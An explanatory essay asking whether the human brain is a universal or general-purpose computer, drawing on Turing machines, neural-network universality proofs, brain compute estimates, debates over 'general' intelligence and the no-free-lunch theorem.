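# Is the human brain a general-purpose computer, and do computations-per-second estimates measure its power?

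## What do "general-purpose computer" and "computations per second" mean?

Writers on artificial intelligence often describe the human brain as a kind of computer and estimate its power, commonly at around 10 quadrillion (10^16) calculations per second. Critics argue that the brain evolved for survival and reproduction, and so is not a general-purpose computer. They also argue that we can learn little from a figure in calculations per second about what a mind can do or how to build a machine that equals it.

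Neither claim follows from the other, though people tend to make them together. A television's video-decoding chip performs billions of operations a second but can only decode video, so a device can have an exact operation count without being general-purpose. A computer from the 1950s, with enough added storage, could in principle run any program that a modern laptop runs, only far more slowly, so equally general-purpose machines can differ in speed by a factor of many millions. Likewise, the usual estimates of the brain's power could be sound or worthless whether or not the brain is general-purpose. Testing either claim requires terms from both the theory of computation and neuroscience.

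### Algorithms, Turing machines and universality

An algorithm, such as long division, is a finite list of exact instructions that a person could follow by rote to reach a result. Logicians of the 1930s called this an "effective method". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives four conditions for one. The instructions must be exact and finite in number; following them without error must produce the result after finitely many steps; a human must be able, at least in principle, to follow them with only paper and pencil; and the work must require no insight or ingenuity. A function here is a rule that pairs each input with one output, such as pairing a whole number with "yes" if it is prime and "no" if it is not. A function is computable if some algorithm produces the right output for every input.

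The reference to paper and pencil dates from the 1930s, when "computer" was the name of a job and many thousands of people in business, government and research made a living doing numerical calculations by rote. The mathematician Alan Turing set out to describe their work in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). He pictured a person calculating on paper ruled into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, and simplified the activity. The person can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance and can be in only a finite number of "states of mind". Each step depends on the present state of mind and the symbols in view. A strip of paper one square wide is enough, because a two-dimensional page is only a convenience.

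What remains is a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each of them blank or carrying one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, a finite set of internal states, and a table of rules. For each pairing of state and scanned symbol, the table fixes what to print, which way to move and which state comes next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* includes a machine with only two states, here labelled A and B, that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on without end. Its rules are the same whatever the scanned square holds:

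| Current state | Prints | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | one square right | B |
| B | 1 | one square right | A |

The machine starts in state A, where it prints a 0, moves right and switches to state B. There it prints a 1, moves right and switches back to A. The state is its only memory, since nothing else in the machine determines whether it prints a 0 or a 1 next. Turing's first example prints the same digits but has four states, because he kept every second square free for rough notes.

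Slightly longer tables can do arithmetic. To add 3 and 4, one writes each number as a row of 1s with one extra, so that 3 is 1111 and 4 is 11111, and puts a single 0 between the rows. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, then moves back to the left end and erases another 1. This leaves an unbroken row of eight 1s, which stands for 7. Four states and a halting state are enough to add any two whole numbers.

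Each of these machines does one job. Turing went on to describe "a single machine which can be used to compute any computable sequence", now known as the universal Turing machine. He treated a table of rules as text, giving every state and every symbol a code made of letters, so that a whole table becomes one long string that can go on another machine's tape. The universal machine keeps this string on one stretch of its tape. Further along, it keeps a record of what the imitated machine's tape holds, which square is under that machine's head, and its current state. The universal machine compares the latest record with the coded rules until it finds the rule that matches, writes a new record with that rule's changes made, and repeats. Without any change to its own table of rules, it produces 0101 when given the string for the two-state machine and adds when given the string for the adding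 machine.

In the technical sense, a general-purpose computer has a memory that holds both program and data and a mechanism that carries out the program's instructions. Nearly every modern digital computer follows this plan.

The Church-Turing thesis is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function for which an algorithm exists. It is a thesis and not a theorem because the idea of an algorithm, a procedure that can be followed by rote, without insight, is informal. Turing conceded that any argument for the thesis must ultimately appeal to intuition. As further support, he proved that his definition of computability covers exactly the same functions as one that the American logician Alonzo Church had reached independently, though the two looked quite different. If the thesis is right, the universal machine can compute every computable function, and so can any device able to imitate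 it.

Even a universal machine cannot solve every problem. Turing proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary Turing machine and determine whether that machine will ever print a 0. The definition of "computable" also assumes an endless tape and as much time as the work requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some computable functions may need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. A laptop is therefore universal only in principle, and the same would be true of a brain.

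### Three senses of "general"

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly over whether human intelligence is general. LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that humans are highly specialised. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Much of their disagreement comes from the word "general", which has at least three meanings.

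A system is *universal in principle* if it can compute any computable function, given unlimited time and memory. Hassabis had this meaning in mind when he wrote that a general system can, in theory, learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. He described both human brains and large AI models as approximate Turing machines.

A system is *general in practice* if it can learn and perform a very wide range of tasks with the time and memory actually available. Someone who learns in one lifetime to read, drive, keep accounts and play the violin is general in this sense. Universality in principle does not guarantee generality in practice. For example, a universal machine with only a hundred squares of tape, or with nobody to program it, accomplishes very little. LeCun and three co-authors made a similar argument about people a few months after the podcast, in *AI Must Embrace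 Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They allow for the sake of argument that brains are approximately universal, but reply that with finite memory, time and attention people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

The most demanding meaning is *best at every task*. LeCun's favourite counterexample is chess, at which he said "we suck". Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because a program that plays much better is no longer hard to write. Hassabis replied that it is remarkable that people invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. His reply concerns generality in practice. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about being best at everything, since both accept the "no free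 lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no single method of learning or optimisation works best for every problem. A method does well on some problems because it suits their structure, and the same fit makes it do worse on others. Hassabis granted that any finite system must therefore specialise to some degree.

The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter use "universal intelligence" to mean the ability to achieve goals across all computable environments. This is a measure of performance, so despite the name it is closer to "best at every task" than to "universal in principle".

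The disputes about the brain divide along these lines. The neuroscientist Romain Brette addresses universality in principle when he argues, in *'The Brain, In Theory,' an excerpt* (2026), that brains are not programmable and so are not literally computers. Whether a brain shaped by life on the savannah can master calculus or software engineering is a question about generality in practice. So is whether natural selection left people with biases that make them poor reasoners outside the settings in which they evolved, unless the comparison is with a perfect reasoner, in which case the question is about being best. Comparisons with chess programs, or with bats that find their way by echo, are also about being best at particular tasks. Arguments about dangerous AI are about what machines can do on real hardware, so they too concern generality in practice.

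### Neurons, spikes and synapses

Most estimates of the brain's computing power begin with its neurons, which are cells specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites take in signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries signals away. When the voltage across the neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, travels down the axon. At the axon's far end are synapses, the junctions with other cells. A spike that arrives at a synapse can release a chemical into the narrow gap, and the chemical raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron, making it more or less likely to spike. Neuroscientists call the size of this effect the synapse's "weight". Weights change with past activity in the two neurons, and these changes are part of how the brain learns. Neurons also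 influence one another in other ways, including through direct electrical contacts and chemicals that diffuse widely through the tissue.

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, cites a count of 86.1 billion neurons in an adult male brain, give or take 8.1 billion, and a similar number of other cells. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates fall between 1,000 and 10,000 per neuron, or about 10^14 to 10^15 in all.

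Firing rates are even less certain. Some neurons can exceed 100 spikes per second, but the average is far lower. Carlsmith uses a range of 0.1 to 1, mainly because the brain's energy supply limits how often neurons can fire. One calculation based on that supply put the average in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, at 0.16 spikes per second. It also implied that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume higher rates, between 1 and 10. Recording methods may have contributed to these higher numbers, because electrodes pick up active cells more readily than quiet ones.

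### Units of computing power

A computer's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, and units of speed differ in what they count as an operation. The most exact is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. A FLOP total is an amount of work, while FLOP/s, the number of FLOP performed per second, is a rate, so they differ as distance differs from speed. In 2020, a V100, a processor used for AI, cost roughly $10,000 and could perform about 10^14 FLOP/s.

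The roboticist Hans Moravec measured machines and brains in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is a single step of a computer's program, such as adding two numbers, comparing two values or fetching an item from memory. Because not every instruction is arithmetic, there is no fixed conversion between MIPS and FLOP/s. According to Scientific American's *Merging of Mind and Machine*, it took ninety years for a $1,000 computer to reach one MIPS.

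The best-known brain estimate uses a looser unit. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "calculations per second", or cps, without settling on what a calculation is. At one point he equates a million billion calculations per second with a billion megaflops, which makes a calculation the same as a FLOP. Elsewhere, his projections for 2000 and later assume "neural net connection calculations", which he considered at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. The *Singularity is Near Appendix* (2005) uses cps for two brain figures a thousandfold apart, one for reproducing what the brain's regions do and the other for simulating its cells and connections in finer detail. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* expands cps as "computations per second", and the two readings are interchangeable.

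TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a system moves information between its parts, rather than how fast it does arithmetic. An edge is a link between two points in a network. A computer traverses an edge by following it from one point to the other, which mostly means fetching information from elsewhere in memory. The speed of moving information can limit a computer more than the speed of its arithmetic. Carlsmith notes that the units that do the arithmetic sit idle if the computer cannot store the information it needs or deliver it in time. He chose FLOP/s for his own estimates on the assumption that memory and communication would be adequate.

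Running compute is the computation needed to use a finished AI system, and training compute is the computation needed to produce it. Training means running the system repeatedly on examples and adjusting it along the way, so the total grows very large. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, played about five million games against itself during training. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and needed about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. A brain estimate in operations per second is a rate for a brain that has already developed and learned, so it corresponds to a machine's running compute.

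## Could a human brain, in principle, compute anything a computer can?

In 2022 the neuroscientist Blake Richards and the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap argued that the brain is literally a computer, as computer scientists use the word. Computer scientists apply it to DNA, quantum and analog computers, none of which work like a laptop, but not to a thrown ball, although its path follows a computable function. According to Richards and Lillicrap, real computers are all physical machinery that could in theory compute any computable function, a property called universality. By this definition, whether the brain is a computer depends on whether it is universal in principle.

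Richards and Lillicrap give two main reasons to think that a human brain could, in principle, compute anything a computer can. A person with pencil and paper can carry out any program that a digital computer can, limited only by time and energy. Artificial neural networks can also compute any computable function, and real neural circuits can presumably do at least as much. Richards and Lillicrap grant that the brain works nothing like a laptop, and they think most of the disagreement over whether it is a computer is about what the word "computer" means.

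Replying to them the same year, Brette objects in *Brains as computers* that the phrase "can in theory" hides the difficult part of the definition. A pile of electronic components "can" also compute any computable function if somebody wires it up correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer. His objection is strongest against the argument from neural networks.

### What neural networks can compute

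That argument goes back to *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943), which treats the neuron as a switch that either fires or stays silent. In the model, the wiring never changes, and time advances in equal steps, each as long as the delay at one synapse. A neuron fires if enough of the neurons that excite it fired one step earlier and none of the neurons that inhibit it did. A neuron that needs two active inputs acts as a logical AND, one that needs only one acts as an OR, and an inhibitory connection supplies NOT.

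McCulloch and Pitts used these parts to build a network that reproduces an illusion, in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin only for a moment but cold if it stays there longer. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor was active at both of the last two steps. The neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago but not two steps ago. Six neurons, including the two receptors, are enough. The same method yields a network for any logical rule about which inputs fired at which recent steps, provided the rule does not require a neuron to fire after complete silence.

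But each rule has its own network, and none of these networks is a universal machine. A network with loops can keep activity circulating and so remember events from long ago, but *n* on-off neurons have only 2^*n* possible patterns of activity. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts that the logician Stephen Kleene and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky later proved such networks equivalent to finite-state automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite-state automaton cannot even check whether a string of any length contains as many a's as b's, because the difference between the two counts can exceed its number of states.

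McCulloch and Pitts noted this limit near the end of their paper. They wrote that a network with a tape, and the means to read and write on it, can compute exactly what a Turing machine can, while a network without a tape can compute only part of that. The kind of learning they considered, in which a connection starts to work once the neurons on both sides of it have fired together, does not remove the limit. They showed that any network that learns this way behaves the same way as some fixed network with loops.

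Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, overcame the limit without adding a tape. Each unit in their networks has an activity level anywhere between 0 and 1. At every step, its new level is a weighted sum of the old levels and any input, cut off at 0 and 1. They proved that a finite network of such units, with ordinary fractions as weights, can simulate any Turing machine, and that 1,058 units are enough for a universal one.

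The network stores the whole tape in the activity of a few units. One number encodes the tape to the left of the head and another encodes the tape to the right. Each number is a fraction in base 4, with a digit 1 for every 0 on the tape and a digit 3 for every 1, starting from the square nearest the head. If the tape on one side reads 1, 0, 1, the number is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64, or 55/64. To put a 0 in front of these symbols, the network divides the number by 4 and adds 1/4, which gives 119/256. To remove that 0, it multiplies by 4 and subtracts 1. To read the nearest symbol, it multiplies the number by 4 and subtracts 2, then changes any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The result is exactly the symbol on the tape.

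Each extra symbol on the tape requires the number to be four times as precise. A tape of 1,000 symbols therefore needs units that can distinguish activity levels about 10^-602 apart, whereas a unit accurate to one part in 1,000 could hold about five symbols. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (2019) lists infinite precision as one of two unrealistic assumptions behind the proof. The other is that the network may take any number of steps over its input, while practical networks do a fixed amount of work for each symbol. According to *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), simple networks with limited precision and a fixed amount of work per symbol can recognise only what finite-state automata can.

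Universality therefore requires unlimited memory in both cases, either on a tape outside the network or in the endless digits of its activity levels. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) similarly distinguishes networks that control an unbounded external memory from fixed-size networks without one.

Siegelmann and Sontag proved that some network with well-chosen weights is universal, but this doesn't establish that the human brain is. A network of the same size with other weights may compute nothing of interest, and nobody has shown that the wiring of the human brain matches a universal design.

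### Who programs the brain?

Brette's main objection is that in the network models the modeller chooses the weights, treating them as settings and the activity as what the network does with them. A brain has no such division, since its synapses change along with everything else in it. For Brette, a computer is a device that takes instructions from a user and behaves accordingly. *What is computational neuroscience?* describes a box of gas with a heater and a pressure sensor, which is not a computer in this sense. The pressure depends lawfully on the temperature, so the box computes a function, but nobody can instruct it to compute a different one.

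Brette denies that evolution programmed the brain. The genome specifies proteins and constrains development, but it contains no list of synaptic weights and no map of the brain. Programmers write instructions with a goal in mind, whereas natural selection acts on random changes, most of which have diffuse effects such as a bigger brain. He also denies that the brain programs itself by learning. Synapses change according to particular biological rules, which do not allow a cat to turn itself into a chess player. Someone who could rewire the cat's brain might make it one, but that person would be the programmer.

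These points are a good answer to the claim that the brain is universal because its synapses could, in theory, have any weights. They do not apply to a fixed network that receives its program as input. Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network keeps the same weights whichever machine it simulates, and it receives the description of that machine as data, as Turing's universal machine does on its tape. The question is then whether a brain, wired as it is, can take in arbitrary instructions and carry them out.

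People can clearly follow exact instructions. The human computers of the 1930s did, and so does a child who learns long multiplication from a textbook, without anyone directly adjusting the child's synapses. People can also refuse or get bored, but universality concerns what they are able to do. In 2022 Brette conceded that an educated person can execute a series of instructions. He wrote that certain persons might literally be computers in this "trivial" sense, though brains, cats and young children are not. His 2026 book denies that even a person can literally be a computer. The earlier position is easier to defend, since someone who can follow any exact list of instructions meets Brette's own test for being programmable.

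Another reason Brette calls this sense trivial is that engineers modelled computers on the rote calculation that educated people do, so it is no surprise that people can do what computers do. He argues that this does not show that seeing, walking and deciding consist of unconscious calculation. He is right, but his point is about how the brain works, not whether it can compute anything a computer can. A person might recognise faces by a process with no distinct steps and still be able to follow any algorithm on paper.

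### The brain, or the brain plus paper?

Following a universal machine's rules takes very little skill. In 1962 Minsky described a universal Turing machine with seven states and four symbols, so its table of rules has only 28 entries. Anyone who can look up an entry, write a symbol and move one square along the tape can carry out the machine's steps and, with enough paper and time, compute anything a computer can.

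Strictly speaking, however, the universal system is the person together with the paper. A Turing machine's head and table are finite, and they are universal only together with the tape. A brain likewise needs external memory to be universal, because it has a finite number of neurons of limited precision. Richards and Lillicrap argue that a person without paper is still limited only by memory, time and energy. This is true, but many simple devices would also be universal if they had unlimited memory, and nobody knows how to add memory to a brain as one can add sheets of paper.

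A laptop is in much the same position, because its memory is finite too. With 16 gigabytes of working memory and no other storage, it holds about 137 billion bits. The number of possible states is finite, though about 41 billion digits long, so the laptop by itself is a finite-state automaton. It is universal only if somebody keeps adding storage, and a comparison that allows the laptop extra disks should also allow the person extra paper.

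### What errors do to a long computation

A laptop does have one clear advantage over a person with paper, which is that it hardly ever makes a mistake. If a person gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and the mistakes are independent of one another, the chance of getting *n* steps in a row right is (1 − *e*)^*n*. For someone who errs once in 1,000 steps, this chance falls quickly as the computation grows:

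| Steps | One attempt per step | Two matching attempts per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 37% |

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes roughly 200 steps, 100 single-digit products and about as many additions. A person who makes an error in one step per thousand would get the right answer about four times in five. Over 10,000 steps, the chance of making no errors falls to about 1 in 22,000. A modern processor performs billions of steps a second and would be useless with the same error rate.

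The last column shows the effect of checking each step. Paper preserves the state of the work before each step, so the person can do the step, cover the result, do it again and move on only when the two results agree. A mistake survives only if both attempts go wrong in the same way, which happens at most about once in a million steps. This roughly doubles the work. With three matching attempts per step, the error rate falls to about one in a billion. With five, it falls to about one in 10^15, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing a trillion steps correctly. The number of attempts per step only needs to grow with the logarithm of the computation's length.

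The person can also make mistakes when comparing results, but this has little effect. If they overlook one mismatch in every 1,000 and keep the first result, the chance of completing 10,000 steps correctly drops only from 99% to about 98%. Mistakes that are not independent do more harm. Someone who has misunderstood a rule will break it in the same way on every attempt, so repetition will never reveal the problem. A second person or a different method, such as checking a product by division, may catch such a mistake.

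When a person computes on paper and can check the work, errors make a long computation slower and more laborious, but not impossible in principle. Checking helps much less when the person works entirely in their head, because a lapse of memory can erase the record they need to check. Hassabis calls brains approximate Turing machines, and these errors are one good reason for the word "approximate". People are also slow. At one step per second, a billion steps would take about 32 years without sleep.

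### Could people compute more than a computer?

The philosopher John Lucas, in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose, from 1989, argued that human minds can do things that no Turing machine can. They relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that for any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough to prove the basic facts of arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas and Penrose argued that mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their minds do not work by such rules. The standard reply, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam made to an earlier version of the argument in 1960, is that mathematicians can show only that if the rules are consistent, the statement is true, and the rules can prove that too. Nobody has shown that people can tell whether a system complex enough to describe their own reasoning is consistent. Even if Lucas and Penrose were right,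 people could do everything that a computer can.

With arbitrary real numbers as weights, Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can also solve problems that no Turing machine can, because the infinitely many digits of a single weight can encode an infinite list of answers. Such a weight would again need infinite precision, which no synapse has.

### Does everything compute?

The claim that the brain computes would be empty if everything else did too. In 1988 Putnam argued that every ordinary object, even a rock, implements every finite-state automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument before criticising it. Suppose we watch a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its exact physical state never repeats, so we can give its condition in each minute a different label, from s1 to s7. Now take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B.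 If A stands for "s1, s3, s5 or s7" and B stands for "s2, s4 or s6", the rock passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. With other labels it would match any other machine that runs without input. The philosopher John Searle similarly said that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar under some interpretation of its moving molecules.

Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what the rock happened to do. A machine's table also determines what the machine would do in states it never reached, and its steps have to be reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock might have entered a condition with no label, and the match would have failed.

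Chalmers admits that this reply is not enough by itself. Even by the stricter standard, an object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings implements every automaton that takes no input. Automata with inputs cause trouble too. Chalmers compares a machine that always outputs 0 with one that works out whether its input is a prime number and then outputs 0 regardless. If the simple machine is given a dial and a record of all its past inputs, it technically implements the complicated one. He therefore requires the object's parts to match the computation's. If a computation has many components that can vary separately, such as the squares of a tape, the object must have a separate physical part for each of them, and those parts must affect one another in the corresponding way. Very few objects meet this requirement for a complex computation.

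A person who works through a program on paper does qualify. Each square of the imaginary tape has its own square on the page, and if a square had held a different symbol, the person would have written something different next. The rock has neither of these features, so people can run programs in a much stronger sense than rocks can.

Chalmers's standard still allows every object to perform some computation, if only a trivial one, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) points out. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini recommends a "mechanistic" account that excludes rocks altogether. On this account, a system computes only if it has organised parts whose function is to process signals according to a rule, and the rule would work equally well for signals in another physical medium. This excludes rocks, which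 have no function, and stomachs, whose function is to digest particular substances that no other medium could replace.

Piccinini's account also allows for mistakes. If a faulty calculator shows 5 for 2 + 2, then under a purely causal description it may count as having correctly computed some other function. For Piccinini, it has failed to compute the sum. The error rates above rely on the same idea, because a person can get a step wrong only if there is something they were supposed to compute.

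### A computer that nobody can program

Maley (2022), in *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer*, proposes that a physical system computes if it contains representations and a mechanism that manipulates them by responding only to the property that does the representing. This test differs from both Brette's and Richards and Lillicrap's. A digital circuit may represent the number 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0, while an analog circuit may represent it as 86 volts. Changing those voltages in the right way is computation, but warming the circuit with a hair dryer is not. The human computers whom Turing studied also used slide rules, which represent numbers by lengths, but Turing left their use of slide rules out of his model.

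Maley's example from biology is the noctuid moth, which bats hunt by echolocation. The moth's ear produces spikes at a rate that rises with the loudness of the bat's call, so the rate represents how close the bat is. The moth steers away from the sound when the rate is low, and flies erratically or folds its wings and drops when the rate is high. Maley considers this an analog computation because one quantity, the spike rate, represents another, the loudness.

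Halassa, in *Is the Brain a Computer?*, describes a more elaborate case. A fly in a crosswind may point one way and drift another, so it has to combine its heading with its sideways motion to know its true direction of travel. Four groups of neurons each carry a wave-like pattern of activity, and the height and position of each wave represent the length and direction of an arrow. A further group adds the four patterns, and the peak of the combined wave gives the direction of travel. The circuit has fewer than fifty neurons. A mathematical model had predicted how far the connections from each group must shift its pattern for the sum to be correct, and a synapse-by-synapse map of the fly's brain showed those shifts.

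Maley thinks his claim is more than a choice of words because it could turn out to be false. It would be false if the brain used no representations, or if its mechanisms responded to the wrong properties of them. He admits that neuroscientists don't agree on what a representation is, and Piccinini denies that computation requires representations. Halassa answers part of this worry for the fly. Disrupting the circuit impairs the fly's navigation but leaves its other abilities intact, and other circuits use the signal, so the fly itself relies on the representation of direction, which is more than a label scientists have attached.

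Maley drops programmability and universality from the definition of a computer. The moth's circuit computes, but it does only one job and cannot be reprogrammed. A whole brain could consist of such circuits and be a computer in Maley's sense, but not a general-purpose one. So evidence that neurons compute does not settle whether the human brain is universal in principle. The best evidence that it is, given enough paper, is that people can read and carry out a list of instructions they have never seen before.

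## If the brain is universal in principle, is it general in practice?

A person with enough paper could in principle carry out any program, but at one step per second many programs would take longer than a lifetime. How much people can learn and do in that time is a separate question, which LeCun and Hassabis debated in December 2025. LeCun said that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion". Hassabis answered that this was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "in fact extremely general", as The Decoder reported.

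LeCun had taken this position for years. In October 2024 he told an audience at Columbia University that he hated the term "artificial general intelligence" (Currin, 2024, *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*). His reason was that people can think only of problems that human minds can grasp, so they never notice the rest.

### The case against human generality

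In February 2026, Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors set out the full argument. They begin with two things people may mean when they call humans general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as plan, walk, handle small objects and think abstractly. The other is that humans can specialise in any task they choose, whether medicine, plumbing or chess. Goldfeder and colleagues consider both ideas circular, because they define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

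Against the first idea, they argue that an ordinary adult cannot play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. They say that evolution equipped people with the skills needed to survive in the physical world, and that people overlook how specialised those skills are because everyone has them. Against the second idea, they argue that there are limits to what people can achieve through practice. Even Magnus Carlsen plays far worse than a good chess program, and no amount of training would let a person echolocate as well as a bat.

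They reply to Hassabis that limited memory, time and attention limit people to "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They write that people feel general because people cannot perceive their own blind spots.

They also argue that generality would be a poor use of resources. If a system divides a finite supply of energy among infinitely many tasks, each task gets next to nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few tasks will do better at them. Their example is AlphaFold, an AI system designed to predict protein structures. They doubt that a machine built both to predict protein structures and to fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

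The energy argument works only if the tasks have little in common. A child who has learned that unsupported objects fall can use this knowledge to pour water, climb a tree and later drive a car. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, but add that it can also do harm when the tasks compete for the same capacity. How much a general learner loses therefore depends on how much the tasks overlap, and we can't determine that overlap from an argument about infinitely many tasks.

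### Counting the possible problems

The "tiny sliver" is easiest to see with rules that turn yes/no inputs into a yes/no answer. Two inputs can occur in four combinations. A rule must give an answer for each combination, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible rules. In general, *n* inputs have 2^*n* combinations and therefore 2^(2^*n*) rules, a number that grows extremely fast:

| Yes/no inputs | Combinations of inputs | Possible rules |
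|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 1.8 × 10^308 |

LeCun applied this count to the eye in an earlier interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Yann LeCun*). About a million nerve fibres leave each eye. If each fibre is either active or silent, the brain can receive 2^1,000,000 different patterns from one eye, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) ways to sort those patterns into two classes. The part of the brain that handles vision can compute only a minute fraction of these classifications.

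He is right about the fraction. Suppose a brain with fixed wiring has 10^15 synapses, each of which can take any of 1,000 strengths. Both figures are generous. The synapses then have about 2^(10^16) possible settings. There are 2^(2^54) rules on just 54 inputs, and since 2^54 is about 1.8 × 10^16, the rules outnumber the settings. Such a brain could not learn every rule on 54 inputs, let alone on a million.

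But every other physical system fails in the same way. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory can hold the complete list of answers for any rule on 37 inputs, but not for every rule on 38. Even a memory that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would run out at 266 inputs. By this standard, a worm, a person and any machine we could build all handle close to 0% of the possible problems, so the count cannot show that humans in particular are narrow.

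Even if people can solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, that fraction can still contain a very large number of problems, and its size matters less than which problems it includes. Readable books, for example, are a vanishingly small share of all possible strings of a million letters, but an author who could write any of them would be the most versatile in history.

Goldfeder and colleagues partly accept this. They reject any definition of artificial general intelligence that covers everything computable, arguing that no finite system could satisfy it. They conclude that people should stop using the word "general" for both humans and machines. Their position is consistent, but it is a proposal about vocabulary and leaves open whether people can learn a wide range of the tasks that come up in practice.

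### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also makes a mathematical argument in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation. He says there can never be a completely general intelligence because of the "no free lunch" theorems, which he takes to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently. The computer scientist David Wolpert proved the best-known versions in the 1990s. In the version for learning, if we average over all possible rules and give each rule equal weight, every learning method does equally well on cases it has not yet seen.

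The 16 rules on two inputs are enough to show why. Imagine a lamp with two switches. A learner sees whether the lamp is on in three of the four switch positions and has to predict the fourth, with both switches on. The three observations can come out in eight ways, and each of them fits exactly two rules:

| Both switches off | Only second on | Only first on | Rule if the lamp is off with both on | Rule if the lamp is on with both on |
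|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | never on | on only if both switches are on |
| off | off | on | on only if the first alone is on | on whenever the first is on |
| off | on | off | on only if the second alone is on | on whenever the second is on |
| off | on | on | on if exactly one switch is on | on if at least one switch is on |
| on | off | off | on only if both switches are off | on if the switches match |
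| on | off | on | on whenever the second is off | on unless the second alone is on |
| on | on | off | on whenever the first is off | on unless the first alone is on |
| on | on | on | on unless both switches are on | always on |

The learner knows which row it is in but not which column. Any method's prediction for a row is right for one of that row's two rules and wrong for the other. Over the whole table, the method is therefore right for 8 of the 16 rules, which is what tossing a coin would achieve on average.

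The same proof works for any number of inputs. We choose a case that the learner has not seen and pair each rule with the rule that differs from it only in that case. The learner has the same evidence under both rules in a pair, so it makes the same prediction under both and is right under exactly one.

This means that perverse methods do as well on average as sensible ones. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's bowl of oatmeal will be tasty. After two bad bowls, a method that predicts another bad one has no advantage over a method that predicts a good one. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one.

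A similar theorem applies to search. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two programs that search for the lowest point of a landscape, one by always moving downhill and the other by always moving uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the uphill program wins as often as it loses.

### From all possible rules to the actual world

People search for valleys by walking downhill because real landscapes are not random. Giving equal weight to all 16 rules for the lamp is the same as tossing a fair coin for each switch position. The first three tosses don't help predict the fourth, so no learner could do better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that assuming equal weights is, in effect, assuming that learning is impossible.

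People usually wire real lamps with two switches for a purpose. An electrician who sees that a lamp is off with both switches off and on with either switch alone will expect it to be off with both on, because people wire staircase lights that way. The electrician does better than chance because some rules are much more common than others.

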